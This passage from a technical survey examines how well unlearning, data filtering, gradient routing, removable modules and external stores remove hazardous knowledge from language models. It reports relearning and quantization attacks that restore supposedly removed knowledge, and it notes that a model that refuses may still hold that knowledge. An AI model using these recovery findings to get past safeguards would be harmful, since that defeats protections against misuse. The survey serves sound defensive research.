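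k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

This is the guarantee for an edited knowledge base, h ∉ Cn(R ∪ F′), in different notation. Wu and colleagues call a minimal deletion set a minimal deep unlearning set.

In the main example, the target is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model has also learned that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Under one rule, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. The rule fails when X is Y's stepmother. The target therefore follows from the other two facts, so a minimal deletion set consists of the target and either the husband fact or the father fact.

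*Recall* is the share of a minimal deletion set that the method has removed. If there are several such sets, the one with the highest share is used. *Accuracy* is the share of the facts outside that set that the model still knows. For example, if the only fact outside the set is that Sloane Lee was born in 1908, accuracy is 100% if the model still knows it and 0% if it doesn't.

- Removing only the target gives a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1.
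- Removing the target and the husband fact gives 1 for both.
- Removing those two and Sloane's year of birth gives a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 1/2.

Any recall below 1, even 0.8, is a failure by the definition, because the target still follows from the remaining facts. If the target did not follow from them, the removed facts would include a whole minimal deletion set, and recall would be 1.

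Finding the best-matching deletion set is NP-hard in general, so Wu and colleagues generate many sets at random and use the best of those. Their program removes one fact from each way of deriving the target, then treats each removed fact as a new target, because the rules might derive it again. For example, "Xavier's wife is Camila" would restore the husband fact. The program then puts back any fact it did not need to remove. If it never generates the set that a method came closest to removing, the reported recall is too low.

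### A test on invented families

Wu and colleagues used invented facts because they found existing knowledge bases of real facts too incomplete. Some record that country A borders country B but not that B borders A. The invented data covers 100 people across four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships, 300 biographical facts (year of birth, birthplace and job) and 48 rules about families. The researchers fine-tuned four language models on the facts and then tried to unlearn 55 family facts, five for each of eleven relationships, one at a time. Deeply unlearning one fact can require removing more than ten facts.

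The four methods tested were gradient ascent, NPO, task vector and Who's Harry Potter (WHP). The last two begin by overtraining a copy of the model on the target. Task vector then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. WHP leaves the original weights unchanged and lowers the probability of words that overtraining made more likely.

The table gives the average accuracy when recall was at least 0.8.

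| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | WHP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures. With accuracy at 0.8 or higher, recall on Llama 2 was 0.75 for gradient ascent, 0.70 for NPO and 0.58 for the task vector. On Llama 3 it was 0.73, 0.44 and 0.48, respectively. WHP did badly because its recall levelled off at a low value, however strongly Wu and colleagues applied it.

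Removing the target alone was much easier, and gradient ascent did it without a significant loss of accuracy. Accuracy dropped, mainly on related facts, when the method was pushed far enough to remove the supporting facts too. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent with a recall of at least 0.8 kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

These methods received only the target fact, not the facts that imply it, so they could remove those facts only as a side effect of unlearning the target. It isn't surprising that they also removed unrelated facts. The models are also old and small for 2026, although the larger ones did better. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better represent how facts are connected. But the models had learned these facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove than knowledge from pre-training.

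### Graded confidence and a judge

Fixed rules work for invented families, but real facts often support each other only loosely. Someone who attends a company's board meetings and signs its executive decisions may well be its chief executive, though no rule makes this certain. A model may also have high confidence in one fact and low confidence in another. In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore give each fact a degree of confidence and use a judge instead of fixed rules. The paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues about hidden states has a similar title but is a different work.

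To measure confidence, they ask the model whether a statement is true and read off its probabilities for "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They first adjust these probabilities so that, on test statements, they match how often the model is right. The uncertainty is then the entropy

H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the three answers. A fact counts as known if the model chooses "Yes" and H is at most 1 bit. Probabilities of 90% for "Yes" and 10% for "No" give 0.47 bits, so the fact counts. With 60% for "Yes" and 20% for each of the others, H is 1.37 bits and the fact doesn't count, even though "Yes" is still the likeliest answer.

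Next, they look for chains of up to three known facts that lead from the target's subject to its object. They take the candidates from YAGO3-10, a public collection of more than a million facts drawn mostly from Wikipedia and similar sources. A second language model, the judge, rates from 0 to 5 how strongly the facts on these chains imply the target. It must base the rating only on these facts and their uncertainties. *Effectiveness* is the average relative fall in this rating after unlearning. If the rating falls from 4 to 3, the effectiveness for that target is 0.25.

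One target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the model's uncertainty about this from 0.252 to 1.127 bits, so the fact by itself no longer counted as known. But the model still retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties (0.512 bits) and that this company owns Brookfield Place (0.441 bits). The judge inferred the target fact from these two. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because an architect can be known for working with a company without having designed every building it owns.

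Wei and colleagues used five methods, in several configurations, to unlearn 200 facts from each of two models with seven or eight billion weights. In most cases, effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the judge saw the supporting facts than when it saw only the target, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. Among the results that left at least 80% of answers about nearby facts unchanged, the highest effectiveness was 0.585, from NPO on Llama 3. Another method scored 0.904 on the same model but left only 17.5% of those answers unchanged.

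Facts the model was less certain of contributed to the leak. When Wei and colleagues counted only the more certain facts, unlearning appeared more effective because the judge had fewer facts to reason from. A test that ignores uncertain facts will therefore overstate how well unlearning has worked.

The results depend on how reliable the judge is. Wei and colleagues read its reasoning for 50 targets and found no use of outside knowledge. Its ratings also correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students. When the judge rated a target higher than the students did, it was often because they had missed a chain among 50 to 100 supporting facts. When it rated a target lower, it had typically missed a chain itself, so it may have missed some leaks.

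### Finding the supports and cutting them

These two studies measure the problem, and a method from September 2026 tries to fix it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, describe DUMIC (deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts), which looks for the supports and includes some of them in the forget set:

1. Search. Starting from the target's subject, DUMIC asks the model for related facts and follows the names in its answers, looking for chains that end at the target's object. It also uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to read names from the model's internal representations that its answers leave out.
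2. Verify. Another language model checks whether each chain really implies the target. DUMIC then discards chains with any fact that the original model doesn't know with enough confidence.
3. Choose a cut. A *cut* is a set of facts that includes at least one from every remaining chain. Each fact costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and DUMIC picks the cheapest cut.
4. Unlearn. An ordinary method, such as gradient ascent or NPO, unlearns the target and the facts in the cut.

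In the paper's example, the fact to unlearn is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from who their parents are. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's father, 0.7 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.8 that she is Ginny's mother. The sibling fact can be inferred through either parent, so at least one fact about each must be removed. The cut with the lowest total confidence, 1.3, removes the facts that Arthur is Ginny's father and that Molly is Ron's mother.

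Suppose the model also contains, with confidence 0.9, the fact that Arthur and Molly are married, and that the search missed it. After the cut, the model still contains the facts that Arthur is Ron's father, that he is married to Molly, and that Molly is Ginny's mother, so anyone can guess that Ron and Ginny are siblings. If the search had found the marriage, the minimum cut would have removed both facts about Ginny's parents, with a total weight of 1.4.

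Finding the facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every support is a hitting-set problem, which is hard in general. It is easy here, as it was for Buneman and colleagues' chains of tables, because every support DUMIC considers is a chain between the same two ends. But DUMIC merges the verified chains into one network and cuts every connection between the two ends, including combinations that nobody verified, so it may remove more than necessary. The weights are also only a rough measure of usefulness, since a model's confidence in a fact may not match the fact's value.

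### What the cut gains and loses

Wang, Niu and colleagues tested DUMIC on two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. They had language models extract 4,122 facts from the books as a reference, then picked the 100 targets with the most supporting chains for each model. Their effectiveness score has the same name as Wei and colleagues' score but is calculated differently. A chain's confidence is that of its weakest fact, and the score is the fraction by which this confidence falls, so a chain that drops from 0.8 to 0.4 scores 0.5. A chain scores 1 if the model wrongly answers a multiple-choice question about any fact on it. *Local utility* is the share of nearby facts outside the supports on which the model gives the same answer as before.

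The table shows the results for Gemma with NPO and an added term that protects a retain set.

| Forget set | Examples | Effectiveness | Local utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supports found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and the cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Unlearning every support blocked nearly all the chains but changed the model's answers on about four fifths of the nearby facts. The cut avoided most of that damage but lost most of the gain in effectiveness. The same method did better on Qwen, where the cut achieved an effectiveness of 0.883 and a local utility of 0.891.

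The effectiveness score doesn't distinguish selective forgetting from a broken model. Gemma scored a perfect 1.000 after plain gradient ascent on all the supports, but its local utility and its score on a reasoning test both fell to zero. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues describe a similar problem in image generators. They attribute both the return of an erased concept and the damage to its neighbours to the overlap between concepts.

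Some of the cut's advantage came from having more training examples. When Wang, Niu and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, the size of the set with the cut, its effectiveness with the same version of NPO rose from 0.555 to 0.716. The cut's 0.883 is still clearly better, but about half of the original difference was due to the number of examples rather than the choice of supports. At equal size, the cut had higher effectiveness and lower local utility for all five methods tested.

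Effectiveness also fell as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, average effectiveness across the five methods was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. One variant of NPO fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang, Niu and colleagues suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the chains for the added targets, which would leave more chains intact. A hazardous subject could easily contain more than 200 facts worth removing, so this trend matters more than the results for small sets of targets.

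### Questions that need the forgotten fact

Deep unlearning concerns facts that lead to the target. Another way to detect surviving knowledge is to ask questions that the model can answer only by using the target. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August, do this with six kinds of reasoning. If the forgotten fact is "Ada plays the violin", questions of the six kinds might be:

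- Chaining: which section of the orchestra does Ada's instrument belong to?
- Applying a rule: everyone who plays the violin gets a locker, so does Ada get one?
- Using another name: what does Ben's mother play?
- Finding a shared property: what do Ada and Dora, another violinist, have in common?
- Eliminating alternatives: Ada plays the violin, flute or drums, but not the last two, so what does she play?
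- Reasoning backwards: every violinist owns a bow and this person owns none, so could it be Ada?

Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They measured forgetting as the relative fall in accuracy, so 100% means the model gets every question wrong. On Llama 3.1, the task vector method achieved 63.5% forgetting on chained questions but only 27.6% on questions that require reasoning backwards. Gradient ascent achieved 72.0% on direct questions and 33.3% on elimination questions. Some results were negative, which means the model became more accurate after unlearning. For example, a method that redirects the model's attention away from important words in the forget set scored −54.8% on questions that require applying a rule.

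Elimination questions are weaker evidence of a leak than the others, because ruling out the alternatives reveals much of the answer. Chained questions can also mislead, because a model that has lost someone's nationality may still guess the right continent from their name.

The benchmark also tests whether forgotten answers come back when nobody supplies new information. Three recovery methods brought back some answers in almost every case, and answers to multi-step questions usually returned more often than answers to direct questions. Quantization to four bits restored 85.7% of the direct answers and 88.5% of the multi-step answers that gradient ascent had removed from Llama.

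No method did well on all three of forgetting, resistance to recovery and general reasoning. On Llama, RMU kept 99.2% of the model's reasoning score, but much of the removed knowledge came back. PALU, a recent method that acts on the first few words of a sensitive answer, resisted recovery best but halved the reasoning score. It is unclear how much knowledge PALU removed initially, because the paper's text gives 93.0% forgetting while its table gives values between −26.0% and 80.6% for different kinds of question.

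### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

Removing supporting facts can also remove useful knowledge, a loss that none of these measures captures directly, because the same concept may be dangerous in one answer and useful in another. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, August 2026) tests whether unlearning can remove only the harmful uses. Its benchmark covers 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and encryption, with 2,583 pairs of examples that each contain a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept.

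They fine-tuned models on both halves and then unlearned the harmful half. A language model scored answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and answers to harmless questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. *Separation* is helpfulness minus harmfulness. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU did best of the four methods, with helpfulness of 0.52, harmfulness of 0.21 and separation of 0.31. A reference model trained only on the harmless half scored 0.67, 0.05 and 0.62. Gradient ascent reduced harmfulness to 0.08, but helpfulness fell to 0.22.

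The gap can narrow in larger models. RMU's separation rose from 0.26 on the Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights to 0.53 on the one with 32 billion, although the second-best method stopped improving at 7 billion. Which concepts separated well depended more on the model than on the method. For example, questions about automation were among the best separated for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the worst for all four on Llama.

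Training Llama to refuse harmful requests gave a separation of 0.43, better than any unlearning method. Kale and Harris caution that the comparison is uneven, because the refusing model had seen all the harmful prompts paired with refusals. The result also shows a limit of the measure, since a model that refuses may still have the knowledge.

ConceptGuard leaves out the most dangerous subjects. Its harmful and harmless answers also came from different language models, so a method might tell them apart by style. It does not test whether anyone could deduce a harmful answer from the harmless ones. A model that perfectly separated harmful from harmless answers could still explain p to one user and q to another, and anyone who combined the two explanations could deduce h.

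A knowledge base either contains p or doesn't, so deleting p can't block its harmful uses while preserving the harmless ones. A model that met Kale and Harris's goal would therefore be more like a knowledge base behind a censor than one from which p has been deleted.

### Why the knowledge-base guarantee does not carry over

The guarantee for an edited knowledge base would apply to DUMIC if it found every support, had every rule that someone might use to infer the target, and actually deleted the facts in its cut. In practice, it meets none of these conditions.

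The search misses supports. On Gemma, it found 1,376 chains that passed verification, while a search of the reference facts from the novels found 2,794. For 7 of the 100 targets it found no chain, so there was nothing to cut. The reference set is incomplete too, because a model may have learned connections that appear only in reviews and fan pages. And some supports aren't chains from the subject to the object. "Cleo's grandmother is either Ada or Dora" and "Dora has no grandchildren" together imply that Ada is Cleo's grandmother, but the second statement doesn't connect Ada to Cleo.

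Nobody has a complete list of rules for real facts either. Wu and colleagues could compute a deductive closure because they had written down all 48 of their rules. Without such a list, the judge's opinion takes the place of the rules, and a different judge or a later model may find a connection that this one missed. Even a complete list of valid rules would not be enough, because an invalid inference can still give the right answer, as the one about B+H Architects does. Someone looking for hazardous information may be satisfied with a good guess that they can check.

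Unlearning also only weakens a fact, whereas an editor would delete it. Wang, Niu and colleagues define success as bringing the confidence of the target and of every chain below a threshold, but many weak chains together can still be strong evidence. If ten independent chains each had a 30% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one was correct would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The weakening may not last, because DUMIC removes its cut with the same kinds of methods whose effects Qian and colleagues reversed by quantization. Its experiments don't test whether the facts can be recovered.

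Unlearning can make a model more confident of other facts, whereas deleting facts from a knowledge base never adds a conclusion. When Wang, Niu and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added weights and unlearned only the target facts, three of the five methods had negative effectiveness on Qwen, meaning that the model became, on average, more confident of the facts that imply the targets.

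## Leaving hazardous knowledge out or storing it in a removable part

RMU, DUMIC and similar methods are meant to remove knowledge from weights that already hold it. A developer can instead leave the hazardous text out of training, or train the model so that the knowledge collects in a part that is easy to delete. Both approaches require someone to decide what is hazardous before an expensive training run, and correcting a mistake may mean repeating the run.

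### Filtering documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents on the biology that WMDP covers. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from WMDP's collection of 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. More than 90% pass at this stage.
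2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those it rates as probably hazardous.

Few documents reach the classifier, so running it took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of the documents for a shorter final stage, which used more specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

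Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous texts no longer produce their usual activations, lowered those scores further. In a second test, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

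O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge was harder to restore after filtering than after safeguards added once training was complete. The filtered models were strongly resistant to up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo the later safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

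Filtering did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. They also found no clear benefit from adding false documents about the hazardous topics to the training data, and fine-tuning filtered models on these documents often raised the scores.

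A filtered model meets the standard of exact unlearning for every document the filter removed, but it may still infer h from the documents that remain. The filter also removes many harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

### Filtering single words

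When an article contains one hazardous paragraph, a document filter must either discard the whole article or keep the paragraph. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They therefore filter individual tokens. This keeps more of the harmless content than discarding whole documents, just as weakening an axiom keeps more than deleting it.

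Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features. Another model described each feature in words. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the rest of the data.

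Rathi and Radford compared two ways of using the labels. *Masking* leaves medical tokens in the text but ignores them when computing the loss, so the model receives them as input but isn't trained to predict them. *Removal* also ignores them in the loss, but replaces them with a placeholder in the text. With removal, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both reductions were greater for larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other subjects did not.

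Relearning medicine was also slower after filtering than after unlearning with RMU. To bring the largest models back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after removal, 3 times as many after masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The difference between removal and masking suggests that a model learns something from words it reads but is not trained to predict. Rathi and Radford had warned that masking might let a model form representations of the hidden topic from context.

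A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was removed from its training data. After the same refusal training, the model trained with removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not refuse noticeably more other questions. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because it only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. The model was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for two removed subjects.

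The method depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also removes more harmless text. Larger models might still learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. The classifier also selects text about medicine, which isn't always the text that improves a model's medical ability.

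### Routing a topic to reserved weights

Anthropic calls filtering a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A vaccine researcher and an anonymous user get the same model unless the developer pays for a second training run. An alternative is to train on all the data and confine knowledge of the restricted topic to weights that the developer can delete.

*Gradient routing*, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, does this by controlling which weights each text can change. Ordinary training works backwards from the model's error to find how much each unit contributed to it. Write g(v) for the contribution of a unit v that feeds into later units u. Gradient routing computes

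g(v) = Σ α(v,u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v,

where the sum runs over the units u, and ∂u/∂v is the effect of v on u. With α = 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. Setting α = 0 on a connection blocks the error signal there, and the developer can choose different values of α for different texts. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two parts, a and b, and a text about zorite calls for a higher output. Ordinary training would raise both. If the developer blocks the signal to a, only b rises, and deleting b later takes the change away.

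To remove a topic, Cloud and colleagues add new units to some layers and train the whole network from scratch. They reduce or reverse learning from the topic's tokens in the original units. After training, they delete the new units and briefly fine-tune the rest on harmless text to repair the damage.

In a test on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. This is surprising because the unlabelled stories trained the original units in both cases. Cloud and colleagues explain the result by *absorption*, in which the new units learn features from the labelled stories that are useful for every forest story. The new units then also help predict the unlabelled stories, which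 leaves less error for the original units to correct.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Cloud and colleagues confined only the token "California" to one number in a model's internal vectors. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the more text Cloud and colleagues routed, the worse it got. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. In a test on a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 tokens related to virology. Deleting the reserved units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts but by 1.94 on ordinary web pages. After a short repair and retraining on two hazardous documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the hazardous texts and 0.03 higher on the web pages. The removal was therefore selective in the end, but retraining on two documents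 is a very mild attack.

### Stricter routing and wrong labels

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called *selective gradient masking*. They reserve a small part of every layer for the restricted topic and divide the training texts into three groups:

- For texts labelled as restricted, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- For texts labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the others learn to work without them.
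- For texts with no clear label, the whole network makes the prediction and all the weights can change.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Cloud and colleagues blocked the error signal at certain units, which also disturbed learning in earlier layers and still let restricted texts change some of the other weights. Shilov and colleagues later computed all the changes from these texts normally, then discarded those to weights outside the reserved part.

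One experiment tested the effect of missing labels on a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted topic. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removable part was deleted, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Leakage was therefore about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish. A filter's leakage is 100% by this measure, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

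A second experiment by Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's own topic labels, but articles under other headings also contain some biology. The model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles (the weaker filter), and even than one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well (the stricter filter). It still predicted text on those three other subjects better than the model with the stricter filter did. An attacker needed 350 fine-tuning steps to restore its biology, the same as for the stricter filter, compared with 325 for the weaker filter and 50 for RMU. The method required 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The models were too small for WMDP, so these results measure how well they predict text, and poor prediction does not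 prove that a dangerous ability is absent.

### Modules that an operator can switch off

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several topics at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each restricted topic to every layer, beside a large core. A layer's output is

h_out = Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

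where h_in is the input, Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules, and mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Training works as follows:

1. On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns. With a certain probability, a randomly chosen module joins in, so that the core works with or without modules.
2. On text about a restricted topic, the core and that topic's module make the prediction together. The module always learns. The core learns only with a probability that the developer sets.
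3. When the model is in use, the operator switches on the modules that a particular user may have.

Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible models from a single training run. Roland and colleagues tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They express performance as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same result, so 1 means no loss. With 800 million weights, GRAM nearly matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. It also stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on topics that should have been absent, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Absorption presumably explains GRAM's lower score.

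Roland and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, could recover the removed knowledge. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering and much better than an unlearning method. But they expect a stronger attack to recover some of the knowledge, even from filtered models. They also don't know how instruction training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, would affect the separation.

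In the 800-million-weight experiment, the core also learned from half of the batches on restricted topics, and deleting a module can't undo those changes. A simpler design avoids this by training the core only on general text, freezing it, and then training a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*, for each topic. Deleting an adapter restores the original core exactly. With complete labels, this design worked about as well as GRAM, but performance fell when several adapters were active at once. With half the labels missing, it was no better than filtering, because the core had learned from the unlabelled hazardous text.

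Switching a module off keeps its hazardous knowledge only from people who cannot switch it back on, as with the censor that left the knowledge base unchanged. The developer therefore has to delete the module before releasing the model's weights openly.

All these methods have to begin in pre-training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge that a model already has into new modules that can be deleted. The models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel modules, called experts. Selective gradient masking alone did little, and the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP's biology questions after the new experts were deleted. Masking stops the old experts from learning from new hazardous text but doesn't remove the knowledge already in them. Even with two further mechanisms that push knowledge out of the old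 experts, the remaining weights still accounted for 30.5–36.6 points of the score until a separate clean-up step.

### Separating concepts in image generators

A picture of a restricted object can also teach an image generator about light, shadow and composition, which a developer would like it to learn. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a generator with three branches, for permitted objects, restricted objects and everything the two have in common. Each caption is split among the branches. If trucks are restricted, "a truck on pale pavement" becomes "a truck" for the restricted branch and "an object on pale pavement" for the shared one. The restricted branch is discarded after training.

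A small experiment tested this with handwritten digits. The permitted digits, 0 to 4, appeared only in thin strokes, and the restricted digits, 5 to 9, in both thin and thick strokes. After deletion, the model could draw a thick 4, which was not in its training data, and did not draw the restricted digits.

The larger test used ImageNet, with 131 dog-related classes as permitted concepts and the other 869 as restricted. The table gives the results for two types of generator. Accuracy is how often a separate classifier recognised the requested class, and recall is how much of the variety in the real pictures the generated ones cover.

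| Generator and training | Permitted accuracy | Restricted accuracy | Restricted recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion, all data | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion, permitted data only | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion, restricted branch deleted | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| MMJiT, all data | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| MMJiT, permitted data only | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| MMJiT, restricted branch deleted | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

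Deletion worked as well as never training on the restricted pictures, as measured by the classifier, and one generator modelled the permitted pictures better after deletion. But recall for the restricted classes was several times higher than after training on permitted data only. Some of this difference must be intended, since the shared branch is meant to retain backgrounds and lighting from restricted pictures. The recall score doesn't measure how much of the rest would help someone rebuild a restricted object.

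### Keeping facts in an external store

In the third design, much of the knowledge can stay in a separate store instead of the weights. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant entries in the store and adds them to what the model reads. *Breaking the Language Model Monolith* (Shi, 2026) criticises ordinary language models because they can't update their knowledge without costly retraining and because they memorise sensitive training data. With a store, anyone with permission can update the knowledge by editing an entry, but the model can still memorise sensitive data unless training keeps that data out of the weights.

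SILO, a design from 2023, trains the weights on public-domain and permissively licensed text. Other text, such as copyrighted books, goes into a store that the model consults only when in use. Deleting a book from the store leaves nothing learned from that copy in the weights, though the model may have learned the plot from a freely licensed summary. Limited-memory language models apply the same principle to single facts. Their training text includes database look-ups, and the loss skips the values that the database returns, so the model learns to look up a birthday instead of memorising it. Skipping these values is a form of masking, and the results of Rathi and Radford suggest that masking alone may not keep a model from learning the masked text. The model can also memorise a birthday that appears elsewhere in the training text without a look-up.

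Deleting every copy of an entry guarantees that no later search of the store can return it. But the network may still infer h from other entries or from what it learned in training, so the system could answer with h even when a search for it finds nothing.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter dual-use knowledge out of a model's training data, keep that knowledge in a database, and let only trusted users' questions reach it. Their test with abstracts suggests that the model could use such a database. This works only while the company controls both the model and the database, since an attacker who has the weights can supply other sources.

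### Drexler's shared stores

The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed stores that would hold much more than text. He expects future AI systems to record knowledge in what he calls quasilinguistic neural representations, which are graphs with vectors in place of words and links in place of grammar. Many systems would read from and add to the same store. Drexler thinks it implausible that a huge network's weights are the best place for detailed facts, and gives the example of a language model that had memorised the first 824 digits of pi. Networks would keep common sense and frequently used skills, and look up the rest.

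Drexler's case for safety depends on people being able to edit the stored knowledge. If separate concepts and rules have more or less separate representations, people could find and change them, somewhat as they would edit a set of statements. A correction in a shared store would reach every system that relies on it. Drexler presents this as a possibility and does not prove it, and parts of his proposal would make deletion harder. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could tell that an entry is about stars but not which claims about them it contains. An editor could then delete everything on the subject but not a single chosen claim. Drexler also wants systems to compare related entries, work out what they imply and record the results. The systems could then derive h from p and q and write it back after an editor had deleted it.

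A critic replied to Drexler with an argument from what he called "conservation of computation". An unconstrained network may do impressive things by means that nobody understands. If it can still do all of them after developers force it to keep its knowledge in simple graphs that people can read, the obvious inference is that the complicated part has moved into whatever they left unconstrained, where it remains as implicit knowledge. Training reinforces whatever improves performance, so stronger training would make this harder to prevent. The critic still thought that such graphs could give a useful broad picture, but not detailed guarantees.

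Drexler said he did not understand the phrase, but agreed that how computation, information and learning capacity are distributed affects where a system holds its knowledge. He rejected the picture of a single agent with a single search process. A system that drives cars does not need quantum physics, and developers could give each system enough capacity for its own tasks but not vastly more. The opaque networks would complement the store rather than replace it.

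This reply is convincing for narrow systems. A small driving network has neither the training data nor the capacity to learn physics at an expert level. The reply is weaker for a network that has to converse fluently on any subject. Such a network needs a large capacity, and a hazardous fact may take up no more room than a sentence. Limiting how much a network can memorise doesn't determine which facts it memorises. The objection does suggest testing whether the system still answers questions about h after an editor deletes h from the store. If it does, the weights or the remaining entries supply the answers.

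### What an auditor can check

An auditor with access to filtered training data can search it and confirm that no document explicitly states h. As with exact unlearning, the auditor must then trust the developer's records that the model was trained on that data. The auditor also has to test the model to find out what it has inferred from the remaining documents.

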